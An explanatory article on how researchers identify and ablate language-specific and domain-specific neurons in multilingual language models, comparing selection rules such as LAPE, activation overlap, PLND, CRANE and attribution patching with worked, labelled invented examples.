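# Language-specific and domain-specific neurons in multilingual language models, and what ablation shows about them

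## What a neuron is, and what it means to remove one

A multilingual language model handles many languages with a single set of parameters. Since 2024, several research teams have reported that small groups of a model's internal units, called neurons, matter far more for one language than for the others. Some have looked for similar groups that matter for computer code, mathematics or medicine. Researchers call these units language-specific or domain-specific neurons. Much of the evidence comes from ablation, in which a researcher overwrites the activity of the chosen neurons while the model runs and measures what the model can no longer do.

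In one of the first large experiments of this kind, *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 70B, an open model that Meta trained mainly on English. A prompt in Simplified Chinese asked the model to imagine itself as a climber on the summit of Everest and describe the climber's emotions and the view. The intact model answered in fluent Simplified Chinese. The researchers then set to zero the 5,153 neurons they had assigned to Chinese, about 0.2% of the model's 2.29 million, and ran the prompt again. This time the model wrote its first sentence in Traditional characters and followed it with an English translation. In the next sentence, Latin letters replaced two of the five characters in Everest's Chinese name. Across all the test questions, GPT-4 rated the Chinese answers 4.30 out of 10 on average before the intervention and 2.46 after it. When the researchers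 set random neurons to zero instead, the average was 4.18.

After the neurons were removed, the model's answer still described a climber at the summit, excited and pleased, but in the wrong script and partly in the wrong language. This example doesn't show whether the model lost its ability to use Chinese or only its ability to control which language it writes in.

### The feed-forward neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value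 Memories*).

In its plain form the block multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

FFN(x) = f(x W₁) W₂

One neuron is one column of W₁ followed by f. It takes in the whole vector x and returns a single number, its activation aⱼ. Geva and colleagues write the same block as a sum with one term per neuron (leaving out a constant):

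FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is the j-th row of W₂, which is the same for every input. Removing neuron j means setting aⱼ to zero, which deletes the term aⱼvⱼ and leaves every other term in that block unchanged. The layers above then receive a changed vector, and their neurons may respond to it differently, so the effect on the output can be larger or smaller than the deleted term would suggest.

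Most recent models use a gated version of the block, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed together with several close relatives. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). It has three matrices, for which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual names: the gate projection G, the up projection U and the down projection D. With ⊗ for multiplication number by number,

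FFN(x) = (Swish(x G) ⊗ x U) D

A neuron now has two input columns, one in G and one in U, and its term in the sum is gⱼuⱼdⱼ. The gate activation, gⱼ, is the output of the Swish function before it is multiplied by uⱼ. Setting either gⱼ or the product gⱼuⱼ to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution. The two choices give different results only when the replacement is a nonzero number, such as an average.

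Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its gate activation is above zero. This convention comes from ReLU, an older activation function that returns zero for any negative input, so a neuron that doesn't fire adds nothing to the output. Swish instead returns small negative numbers for negative inputs, so a gated neuron can count as not firing and still affect the output.

A model's neuron count is its number of layers multiplied by the width of the middle of each block. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 352,000. Pythia 6.9B, one of the models examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), has the same number of layers and equally long token vectors, but it uses the plain block and has about 524,000 neurons. The counts differ because Shazeer cut the number of neurons to two-thirds so that a block with three matrices would have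 no more parameters than a block with two. Neuron count also doesn't closely follow model size. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports 250,880 neurons for Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 229,376 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is twice as large. Removing one per cent of the neurons is therefore a rather different intervention from one model to the next.

Researchers identify a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does. Papers differ, however, in what they count as a neuron. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) treat each column of the projection matrices as a neuron. Read literally, this definition counts the two input columns of a gated neuron separately, so their totals may not be comparable with the ones above.

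A single neuron also often responds to several kinds of text. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had annotators read the texts that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows, and an average of 3.6. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". A block's output, in turn, usually combines the effects of several neurons. In at least 68% of Geva's test cases, the word ranked highest by a layer's output was not ranked highest by any single neuron in that layer. Silencing a neuron removes its contribution to everything it responds to, which is one reason to test more than the language of interest.

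### Perplexity and negative log-likelihood

To put a number on the damage, most of these studies go back to the task on which the model trained, predicting the next token. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over a text of T tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

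Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is measured in nats, and perplexity is e raised to the NLL. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its NLL is 2.30 nats and its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten equally likely tokens.

Each extra nat of NLL multiplies perplexity by e, about 2.7, so an extra 0.69 nats doubles it and an extra 0.1 raises it by about a tenth. This conversion is needed to compare the results of Tang and colleagues, who report changes in perplexity, with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who report changes in NLL. A 5-point rise in perplexity is a doubling, or 0.69 nats, for a language that started at 5, but less than 0.1 nats for one that started at 50. Models are often worse at some languages than at others before any ablation, so raw perplexity changes can make the weaker languages look more fragile than they are.

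Comparing NLLs across languages requires some care, even in nats, because the NLL is an average per token and a model's tokenizer may split a Chinese sentence into many more tokens than its English translation.

### The damage matrix

Showing that neurons are specific to a language requires testing every silenced set on every language, not just that one. The results can be laid out in a damage matrix, with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each language. The entries below are invented and give the rise in NLL, in nats, for a model with selective neuron sets.

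| Silenced set | Tested on French | Tested on Chinese | Tested on Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Chinese | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Vietnamese | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The damage is on the diagonal, where the silenced neurons match the tested language. The next matrix, also invented, has the same diagonal.

| Silenced set | Tested on French | Tested on Chinese | Tested on Vietnamese |
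|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Vietnamese | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the second model, the neurons evidently do something that all three languages rely on. Someone who silenced the French set and tested only French would miss this and might conclude that both models have French neurons, because the damage would be 1.20 nats in each. The ratio of average on-target damage to average off-target damage is 30 in the first matrix and 1.2 in the second.

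Unselective damage of this sort does occur in real models. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that silencing a small set of "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduces accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero, whereas it takes close to 10% of the model's neurons to do the same when they are chosen at random. If a set labelled "French" included a few keystone neurons, ablating it would make performance collapse in French and in everything else.

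### Single neurons before 2024

Researchers were finding and altering individual neurons before today's large models existed. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation systems built on LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their neurons were the 500 units of the encoder's top layer rather than feed-forward units. They guessed that important neurons would reappear in separately trained systems, so they ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of a neuron in another system. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU, the standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. They could also change the tense of a translation from past to present in 67% of cases by altering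 one neuron, which lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Grammatical number and gender were harder to change, with success rates of 37% and 21% using five neurons each.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons with a method called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations, and they limited theirs to a few neurons, or even one. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found single neurons that were active almost only on French text, and others for the programming language Go or for US patent documents. They then fixed the French neuron at zero. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8% and other languages hardly changed. In the largest, the loss on French rose by 0.2%. For a text with a loss of 3 nats, perplexity would rise by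 about 27% in the small model and 0.6% in the large one. A single neuron contributes very little to a language in a model of several billion parameters, so it makes sense that later studies silence hundreds or thousands together.

### Firing, reading and needing

Gurnee and colleagues also warned that probing offers limited insight into causes. Researchers studying language-specific neurons have not always heeded this warning, and tend to conflate three claims: that a neuron fires more for French than for other languages, that a classifier can identify French from the activations, and that the model needs the neuron to handle French. Most people care about the third. Researchers can test the first by running text through the model and counting how often the neuron fires, as Tang and colleagues did with LAPE, a score that is low for neurons active mainly in one or two languages. They can test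 the second by training a probe. Testing the third requires ablation, because the other two methods leave the model unchanged and so can't show what would happen without the neuron.

The sum over neurons shows that how often a neuron fires in a language may not match how much the model's output in that language depends on it. A neuron may fire on every French token but barely change the output, because its vector dⱼ is small or because the uⱼ that multiplies its gate activation is small. Another neuron may fire equally often in all languages but push the output towards words used only in French.

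Activations can carry information about a subject even when the model has no neurons that it needs mostly for that subject, and the clearest case comes from Armstrong and colleagues. They used exam questions from four groups of subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, elementary science), and a linear probe identified the group from the activations more than 85% of the time. When they silenced the neurons most associated with one group, the damage to that group was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. They call the resulting matrices of damage flat, which is a little strong for a ratio of 2.4, but the ratio for languages and code in the same three models was at least 37. Information about the subject seems to be spread over neurons that all the subjects use.

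Le and Li found that neurons can fire for a language without being needed for a task in that language. They silenced the neurons that LAPE had picked out in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3% with the Vietnamese neurons off, and accuracy on a Chinese exam fell from 34.7% to 34.1% with the Chinese neurons off. Silencing equal numbers of random neurons did more harm in both languages. Tang and colleagues, however, silenced LAPE neurons in the same model and saw perplexity rise mostly in the language they had targeted. The two results can both be right, because choosing among four printed answers requires much less Chinese than producing it token by token, and accuracy was only about ten points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. Still, a claim that the model needs certain neurons "for Chinese" has to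 specify the task.

Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. If two groups of neurons do the same job, silencing either one may do no visible damage, even though silencing both would. A positive result applies only to the set as a whole. If silencing 5,000 neurons makes a model worse at Chinese, some of them mattered, but many of the others may not have.

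## Choosing neurons by when and how strongly they fire

Silencing a model's neurons one at a time in every language would take a lot of compute, so most researchers draw up a shortlist first. They run text in several languages through the model, record each neuron's activations, and keep the neurons whose activity differs most between languages. The four main selection rules measure different things and can give quite different shortlists for the same model.

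### LAPE: how evenly a neuron fires

LAPE, the rule of Tang and colleagues, ignores how strongly a neuron fires and counts only how often. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model and recorded the fraction of tokens on which each neuron's activation was above zero. If pₖ is a neuron's firing rate in language k, and there are L languages, the score takes two steps:

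qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_L ln q_L)

The first step turns the rates into shares that add up to one. The second takes the entropy of those shares, which is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln L, for one that fires equally often in all L languages. With three languages, the maximum is about 1.10. Here are three invented neurons.

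| Neuron | French | Chinese | Vietnamese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |

Neuron A's rates add up to 0.66, so its shares are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, and its entropy is 0.087 + 0.141 + 0.141 = 0.37. Neuron B fires slightly more in French than in the other languages, but its entropy is almost the maximum. Neuron C has the same shares as A, and so the same entropy, although it fires on only six French tokens in a thousand.

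To keep out neurons like C, Tang and colleagues added an activity floor. In at least one language, a neuron's firing rate must be above the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B that is 0.515, so A passes and C doesn't. They then take the neurons with the lowest scores, up to 1% of the model. They report about 23,000 for LLaMA-2 70B, which is 1% of all its neurons, so they evidently apply the floor before counting. They assign a neuron to every language in which its rate exceeds the floor, so it can belong to more than one. About a quarter of the neurons they found for Chinese and Japanese were the same.

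A floor of 0.515 is quite demanding, since a neuron has to fire on more than half of a language's tokens. A neuron that fired only on Vietnamese pronouns would fail, however specific it was. The 1% cutoff is just a convention, since every model has a lowest 1%, even a model in which no neuron is specific to anything.

Tang and colleagues also tried two simpler rules. One keeps any neuron that fires on more than 95% of a language's tokens, even if it fires that often in every language. The other computes the same entropy from average activations instead of firing rates. When Tang and colleagues silenced the chosen neurons, neither rule isolated single languages as well as LAPE did.

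Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, modified LAPE to favour neurons with a high peak firing rate:

score = LAPE − λ × (the neuron's highest firing rate in any language)

Neurons with low scores are again selected. Zhang and colleagues set λ automatically, at a value that excludes neurons active in every language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied this procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and obtained a λ of 0.341. With that value, neuron A's score drops to 0.16 while neuron C's stays at 0.37, so the two no longer tie. For each selected neuron, Zhang and colleagues then count the languages in which its rate exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of all rates lie above it. A neuron that exceeds the threshold in only one language is language-specific.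 If it does so in several languages but not all, they call it language-related, and this report calls it a multi-language neuron. LAPE puts both kinds on one list.

### Kojima's ranking: how well a neuron identifies a language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a detector for one language. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a text, which gave one number per neuron per text. To test whether a neuron detects French, they sorted all 3,000 texts by that neuron's number and checked where the French texts ranked.

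The sorted list's score is its average precision. Going down the list, one notes at each French text the fraction of texts so far that are French, then averages these fractions. If the French texts fill the first 500 places, the average precision is 1. If they fill the last 500, it is about 0.09. If they are scattered at random, it is about 0.17, because one text in six is French.

A neuron whose activation is always lower on French than on other texts identifies French as reliably as one whose activation is always higher. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept both the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000 neurons in their ranking. The method they adapted, which other researchers had designed to find neurons that respond to particular word senses, kept only the top neurons and used each neuron's highest activation on a text. Kojima and colleagues used the average instead, because they wanted neurons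 that respond throughout a text rather than at one word. When they steered the model into a chosen language, setting both groups of neurons worked better on average than setting either group alone.

The results of this ranking are hard to compare with the others for two reasons. First, Kojima and colleagues list 1,359,872 neurons for LLaMA-2 7B, nearly four times the 352,000 in its feed-forward blocks. Their figure equals the number of outputs of all seven weight matrices in each of the 32 layers, so it includes units of the attention blocks. Second, they always select 2,000 neurons per language, which is 0.9% of the neurons in the smallest model they tested and 0.15% of those in LLaMA-2 7B.

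Second, the ranking compares one language with all the others. A neuron that responded equally to French and Spanish would place both sets of texts at the top of the list and score only about 0.5 for either language, so it would probably miss both shortlists. This rule therefore accounts for some of the separation in XGLM-564M, the smallest model, where any two languages shared fewer than 5% of their neurons and Kojima and colleagues conclude that the neurons are unique to each language. The largest overlap in that model was between French and Chinese, at 93 neurons, which doesn't seem to reflect linguistic kinship.

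### The share score: how much of a neuron's activity one domain accounts for

Armstrong and colleagues measure the size of the activations. For each neuron they take M(d), the average absolute activation over all tokens in domain d, and divide it by the sum over all K domains:

share(d) = M(d) / (M(1) + M(2) + … + M(K))

One study compares neuron activity in four domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and code. A neuron's share for a domain is its average absolute activation there divided by the sum of its averages across all four. A neuron that is equally active in all of them has a share of 0.25 in each. If another neuron's averages are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, its Spanish share is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, which is the study's threshold for a strong preference.

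The activation here is measured at the input to the down projection, so it is the product gⱼuⱼ, not the gate activation alone. The product is negative about as often as it is positive, so its values would tend to cancel out in a plain average. Taking absolute values prevents this and ensures that the shares are never negative.

Before ranking neurons, Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% with the highest average activity across the four domains, because silencing those damages performance on everything. They set no minimum activity. Dividing all four averages in the example by a hundred leaves the Spanish share at 0.60, so, as with neuron C, a neuron that contributes almost nothing can rank as high as one that contributes a lot.

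A threshold of 0.60 can select no neurons, whereas taking the lowest 1% always selects some. No neurons passed the threshold when they compared school subjects instead of languages. For the languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed, depending on the model. They silenced far more neurons than that, taking the top 2% by share for each of four domains. These sets hardly overlap, so together they make up about 8% of the model's neurons, and more than four-fifths of the silenced neurons fall below the paper's own threshold.

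### Overlap: how far the activation distributions separate

The newest of the four rules, from September 2026, compares each neuron's whole distribution of gate activations across languages, including the negative values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* starts by building a histogram for each neuron in each of seven languages, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Each histogram has 400 bins, covering three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's mean. The overlap between two languages is the area that their histograms share:

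overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(density in k, density in k′) dv

Here v is the activation. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide.

The method then splits the languages into two groups. For each possible split, it finds the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other, and it chooses the split where this value is smallest. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate languages. The method shortlists the neuron if the chosen split's largest overlap is no higher than a threshold, set at the first percentile of the overlaps across the model. In Llama-3.1-8B the threshold is about 0.40, so no language in one group may share more than about 40% of its distribution with a language in the other.

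Here is an invented neuron with only four bins. The entries are the fraction of tokens in each bin.

| Gate activation | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

The neuron is positive on every token, so its firing rate is 1 in all three languages. Its LAPE is therefore the maximum, 1.10, and LAPE would never select it. But its activations in French clearly differ from those in the other two languages. The overlap between two languages is the sum of the smaller entry in each column. This is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for French and Chinese, 0.20 for French and Vietnamese, and 0.90 for Chinese and Vietnamese. If French is set apart, the largest overlap between separated languages is 0.20. Either of the other splits separates Chinese from Vietnamese, which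 raises it to 0.90. The method therefore sets French apart and, because 0.20 is below the threshold, records a French neuron.

Average activations are enough to find this neuron without a full histogram. Its average is 1.50 in French, 0.50 in Chinese and 0.55 in Vietnamese, so Kojima's ranking would probably place it near the top for French. A share score based on these averages would be 0.59 for French, compared with 0.33 for a neuron whose averages are equal in all three languages. LAPE misses the neuron because it records only whether a neuron fires, not how strongly.

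A neuron that fires often in every language except one is a more awkward case. Suppose it fires on 5% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its LAPE is 1.84, close to the seven-language maximum of 1.95, even though its activity distinguishes English well. The share score also misses it, because English has the smallest share rather than the largest. Kojima's ranking would put the neuron at the bottom of the English list and keep it, and the overlap method would assign it to English.

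Neurons of this kind seem to be common for English. In three models, between 63% and 72% of the single-language neurons that the overlap method assigns to English have a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. They are called English neurons, despite being nearly inactive on English and active on the other languages, because the convention is to assign a neuron to the smaller group of languages. They may still matter for English, because processing it may require them to stay inactive. In the paper's steering experiments, these were the neurons that could shift the output away from English.

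Earlier studies found far fewer neurons specific to English than to other languages. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and speculated that a model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. In a model tuned for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found 46 language-specific neurons for English and an average of 613 for the other languages. They suggested that English shares its neurons with nearly every other language, so those neurons count as general. The negative activations offer a third explanation, which is that LAPE-style rules can't detect many of the English neurons. There is direct evidence for this, since the overlap method finds 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B where LAPE finds 61. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because 188 is still far below the 780 for French or the 915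 for Indonesian.

The table below shows how each rule would treat four kinds of neuron. Its entries follow from the formulas, assuming large differences between languages.

| The neuron… | LAPE | Kojima's ranking | Share score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires in one language only | selected | selected (top) | selected | selected |
| is always positive, but much higher in one language | missed | selected (top) | selected | selected |
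| fires in every language but one | missed | selected (bottom) | missed | selected |
| fires only in Chinese and Japanese | selected for both | probably missed | probably missed | selected as a multi-language neuron |

LAPE also depends on where in the block you measure activations. Gate activations are positive about a quarter of the time, and the rate varies between languages. The product gⱼuⱼ is positive half the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points, so its firing rate carries almost no information about language. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons using the product instead of the gate, the ratio of on-target to off-target damage fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 274 to 194 for the neurons found by the paper's own method.

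The overlap method selects almost the same neurons with any number of bins from 50 to 800, and with other measures of the distance between distributions, as long as they don't depend on the scale of the activations. Two that do, the Wasserstein and energy distances, gave a much larger and rather different selection because they rank neurons with widely varying activations first. Splitting the languages into exactly two groups suited nearly all the selected neurons, since only 50 of the 3,626 could have supported a third group. The method has one weakness in common with the share score. A neuron with tiny activations can still be selected, because each histogram adjusts to the neuron's own range.

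The choice of rule strongly affects which neurons are selected. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the same seven languages, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the overlap method selects 2,972 single-language neurons, but only 989 are on both lists. A figure such as "1% of the model's neurons are language-specific" therefore depends mostly on the rule and its cut-off.

### The choice of languages and texts

All four rules compare languages with one another, so a neuron's label depends on which languages the researchers included. Neuron A has firing rates of 0.60 in French and 0.03 in both Chinese and Vietnamese. If its rate in Spanish is 0.55, adding Spanish to the comparison raises its LAPE from 0.37 to 0.89. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is relative in this way. With only one language, the score is useless because every neuron has a single share of 1 and therefore an entropy of zero.

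The choice of comparison languages can greatly change how many neurons count as Chinese. The overlap method finds only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that belong to Chinese alone, and 232 that belong to Chinese and Japanese together. Without Japanese in the comparison, most of those 232 would presumably count as Chinese neurons. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no overlap between their sets, but their comparison included neither Japanese nor any Romance language besides Spanish. Including French or Japanese would have been a much stronger test of that separation. Even seven languages are few for models that handle dozens, and a neuron on the French list may well fire just as much for Italian.

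Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to remove this dependence. They also objected that a cut-off at zero discards whatever information negative activations carry. They instead rank neurons separately for each language, by how often the activation exceeds a 90th percentile. Their formula takes this percentile from the neuron's own activations in that language, but every neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile about 10% of the time, so the ranking would be meaningless. The method works only if the percentile comes from the overall distribution of activations, as their description in words suggests. Even then, it doesn't check whether a neuron that is highly active in Hindi is equally active in Urdu or English. Some dependence on other languages seems hard to avoid, because calling a neuron specific to Hindi is a claim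 about how it behaves in other languages. The neurons this method selects are largely different from LAPE's.

The choice of texts also affects which neurons are selected. Wikipedias in different languages cover different subjects, so a neuron that responds to a subject may look like a neuron for a language. The risk is higher for Armstrong and colleagues, partly because they used only about 49,000 tokens per domain, compared with Tang's 100 million. They also took their English from Wikipedia articles but their Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated sentences, so a neuron that responds more strongly to short, isolated sentences than to encyclopedia prose could end up with a high Spanish or Chinese share. Kojima and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing all six languages from the same two multilingual datasets.

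Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the corpus. They selected neurons using answers to maths problems in ten languages, then repeated the selection with a second set of maths problems. Of the language-related neurons, 92.3% were the same both times, compared with only 80.7% of the language-specific ones. They regard this as good stability, but both datasets consist of maths problems, so the test was fairly easy, and even so about a fifth of the language-specific neurons changed.

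## Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Activation rules can select a neuron that fires for French even if it has no effect on how the model processes French. A second family of methods is designed to estimate that effect before any ablation. PLND measures how much a neuron changes the output of its own layer. CRANE traces the model's final score back to individual neurons, and attribution patching estimates how much the final score would change if a neuron took a different value.

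### PLND: the change in a layer's output

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, wanted a method that needs only ordinary text in each language. Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND) takes one text c at a time and compares a layer's output with and without the neuron N:

importance(N, c) = ‖output without N − output with N‖

The bars denote the length of the difference vector. A neuron goes on the French list if its importance reaches a preset threshold on every French text in the collection.

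Computing this separately for each neuron would be slow, but in the feed-forward block there is a shortcut. Removing neuron j deletes the term gⱼuⱼdⱼ from the sum, so its importance on a token is the size of that term:

importance = |gⱼuⱼ| × ‖dⱼ‖

One forward pass gives gⱼuⱼ for every neuron, and the lengths ‖dⱼ‖ are fixed. Suppose one neuron has a gate activation of 2.0, a uⱼ of 0.01 and a dⱼ of length 1, while another has values of 0.5, −1.2 and 1.5. LAPE counts both as firing, but the first has an importance of 0.02 and the second 0.9.

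PLND also covers the attention block, where queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values carry the information it draws. Zhao and colleagues treat each column of the query, key and value matrices as a neuron. The shortcut works for value columns. For a query or key column, they subtract its contribution from the raw attention scores, recompute the attention weights and use the size of the change to approximate the column's effect. Because this measures a change in attention weights rather than in an output vector, a given threshold isn't equivalent for value columns and for query or key columns. They give no formula for the attention block's output matrix or for the gate matrix, although zeroing a gate column would remove the same term as zeroing the matching up column.

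They found that removing 0.13% of neurons nearly eliminated two models' ability to summarise text in the target language. This figure is not directly comparable with LAPE's 1%, because they count an up column and its matching down row as two neurons, even though removing either has the same effect.

More seriously, the selection rule never compares languages, so a neuron that adds a large vector on every token of every language is selected for all of them. Zhao and colleagues report that neurons on every language's list make up 0.02% of the model, which isn't negligible next to 0.13%. The requirement to pass on every text also gets stricter as the collection grows, so it was stricter for English, with 180,000 texts, than for Chinese, Spanish and Russian, with 20,000 each. Finally, PLND measures only the change in the layer's own output, and later layers may cancel that change or not respond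 to it.

### CRANE: relevance traced back from the output

Le and Li's CRANE works backwards from the model's output. It computes a score from the output for each text in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, then applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the score among the units that produced it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and each unit's share is its relevance. If two units contributed 4 and 2 to a score of 6, their relevances are 4 and 2. LRP repeats this division layer by layer towards the input, keeping the total the same. Combining a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text gives one number per neuron per text.

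For each neuron and language, CRANE then computes the kurtosis of these numbers across texts:

kurtosis(R) = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance on a text, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values of R lie much farther from the mean than the rest. Le and Li normalise kurtosis within each layer and keep the neurons above a threshold as candidates for each language. They describe the selected neurons as having high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others, but their published algorithm ranks neurons by kurtosis in the target language alone.

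They use kurtosis because of an intuition that the neurons a model needs for a language will have more concentrated or heavy-tailed relevance in that language. It is hard to see why this would be true. Here are three invented neurons, each measured on 100 French texts.

| Neuron | Relevance | Mean | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 on fifty texts, 1.1 on the other fifty | 1.0 | 1 |
| E | 1 on one text, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 98 |
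| F | 0.001 on one text, 0 on the rest | 0.00001 | 98 |

Neuron D contributes to every French text and has the lowest possible kurtosis. Neuron E contributes to one text in a hundred, perhaps because of the text's subject, and has a kurtosis of 98. Neuron F contributes a thousandth as much as E but has the same kurtosis, because dividing by σ⁴ removes all information about size. Ranking by average relevance instead of kurtosis would put D first, and a comparison of the two rankings would be useful.

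Le and Li acknowledge that kurtosis is only one possible statistic, and they use ablation to test which candidate neurons are necessary to the model. Ablating their Vietnamese set damaged the model's Vietnamese much more than ablating random neurons did, but ablating their Chinese set damaged its Chinese less than ablating random neurons did.

The relevance scores may also be unreliable. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested LRP on small networks with hand-set weights, so the correct explanation was known. As the networks' gates came closer to fully open or fully shut, their accuracy rose from 90.1% to 99.8%, but the share of test cases in which LRP gave every input zero relevance rose from 0.2% to 6.5%. This is a reason to check CRANE's scores, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because CRANE uses a newer version of LRP designed for transformers.

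### Attribution patching: a gradient in place of many runs

Attribution patching approximates activation patching, which is exact but slow. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, copies one neuron's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. The prompts might be 'The French word for "dog" is' and 'The Spanish word for "dog" is', and the metric might be the model's raw score for "chien" minus its score for "perro".

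Testing every neuron this way takes a separate run for each. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using a gradient instead, the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient

Here a is the neuron's activation in the run to be altered, and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the French prompt and 0.5 on the Spanish one, and that the metric on the French prompt is 4.0, with a gradient of 0.6. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.6 = −0.9, so giving the neuron its Spanish value should lower the metric to 3.1.

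This method gives each neuron one score per pair of prompts. Researchers combine the scores over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring neurons. For example, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) kept the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons for each of 46 language and reasoning tasks.

The choice of prompts limits what the method can find. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, because a′ − a is zero. This filters out neurons that respond only to the wording of the question, but it also excludes any neuron that French and Spanish use equally. Longer texts are harder to compare because a French paragraph and its Chinese translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so their activations have no obvious pairing. One solution is to set a′ to zero, or to the neuron's average in other languages. The formula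 then estimates, with little compute, the effect of zero-ablation or mean-patching, and it works on any text.

#### When the linear estimate fails

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly between a and a′. If the gradient in the example rises steadily from 0.6 at an activation of 2.0 to 1.2 at 0.5, the average gradient is 0.9 and the true effect is −1.35, which is 50% larger in magnitude than the estimate of −0.9.

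Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the missing part from the metric's second derivative, which takes an extra backward pass. Their reliability score is the size of the missing part divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example, the missing part is −0.45 and the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the original estimate. They found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, not from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. Correcting only for that curve gave an error of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

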